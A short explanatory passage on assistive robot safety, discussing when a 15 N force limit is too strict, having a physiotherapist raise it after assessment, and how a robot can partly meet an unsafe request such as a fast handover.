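A force limit can also be too strict. A person who needs more than 15 N of support to stand up has a good reason to ask for a higher limit, and refusing could leave them without help or make them fall. A qualified person, such as a physiotherapist, could raise the limit after an assessment, which would be safer than letting the robot infer a new one from a passing comment.

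The robot can often meet part of an unsafe request. Someone who asks for a dangerously fast handover may be tired of waiting. If so, the robot could fetch the screwdriver more quickly and still slow down as it approaches them.
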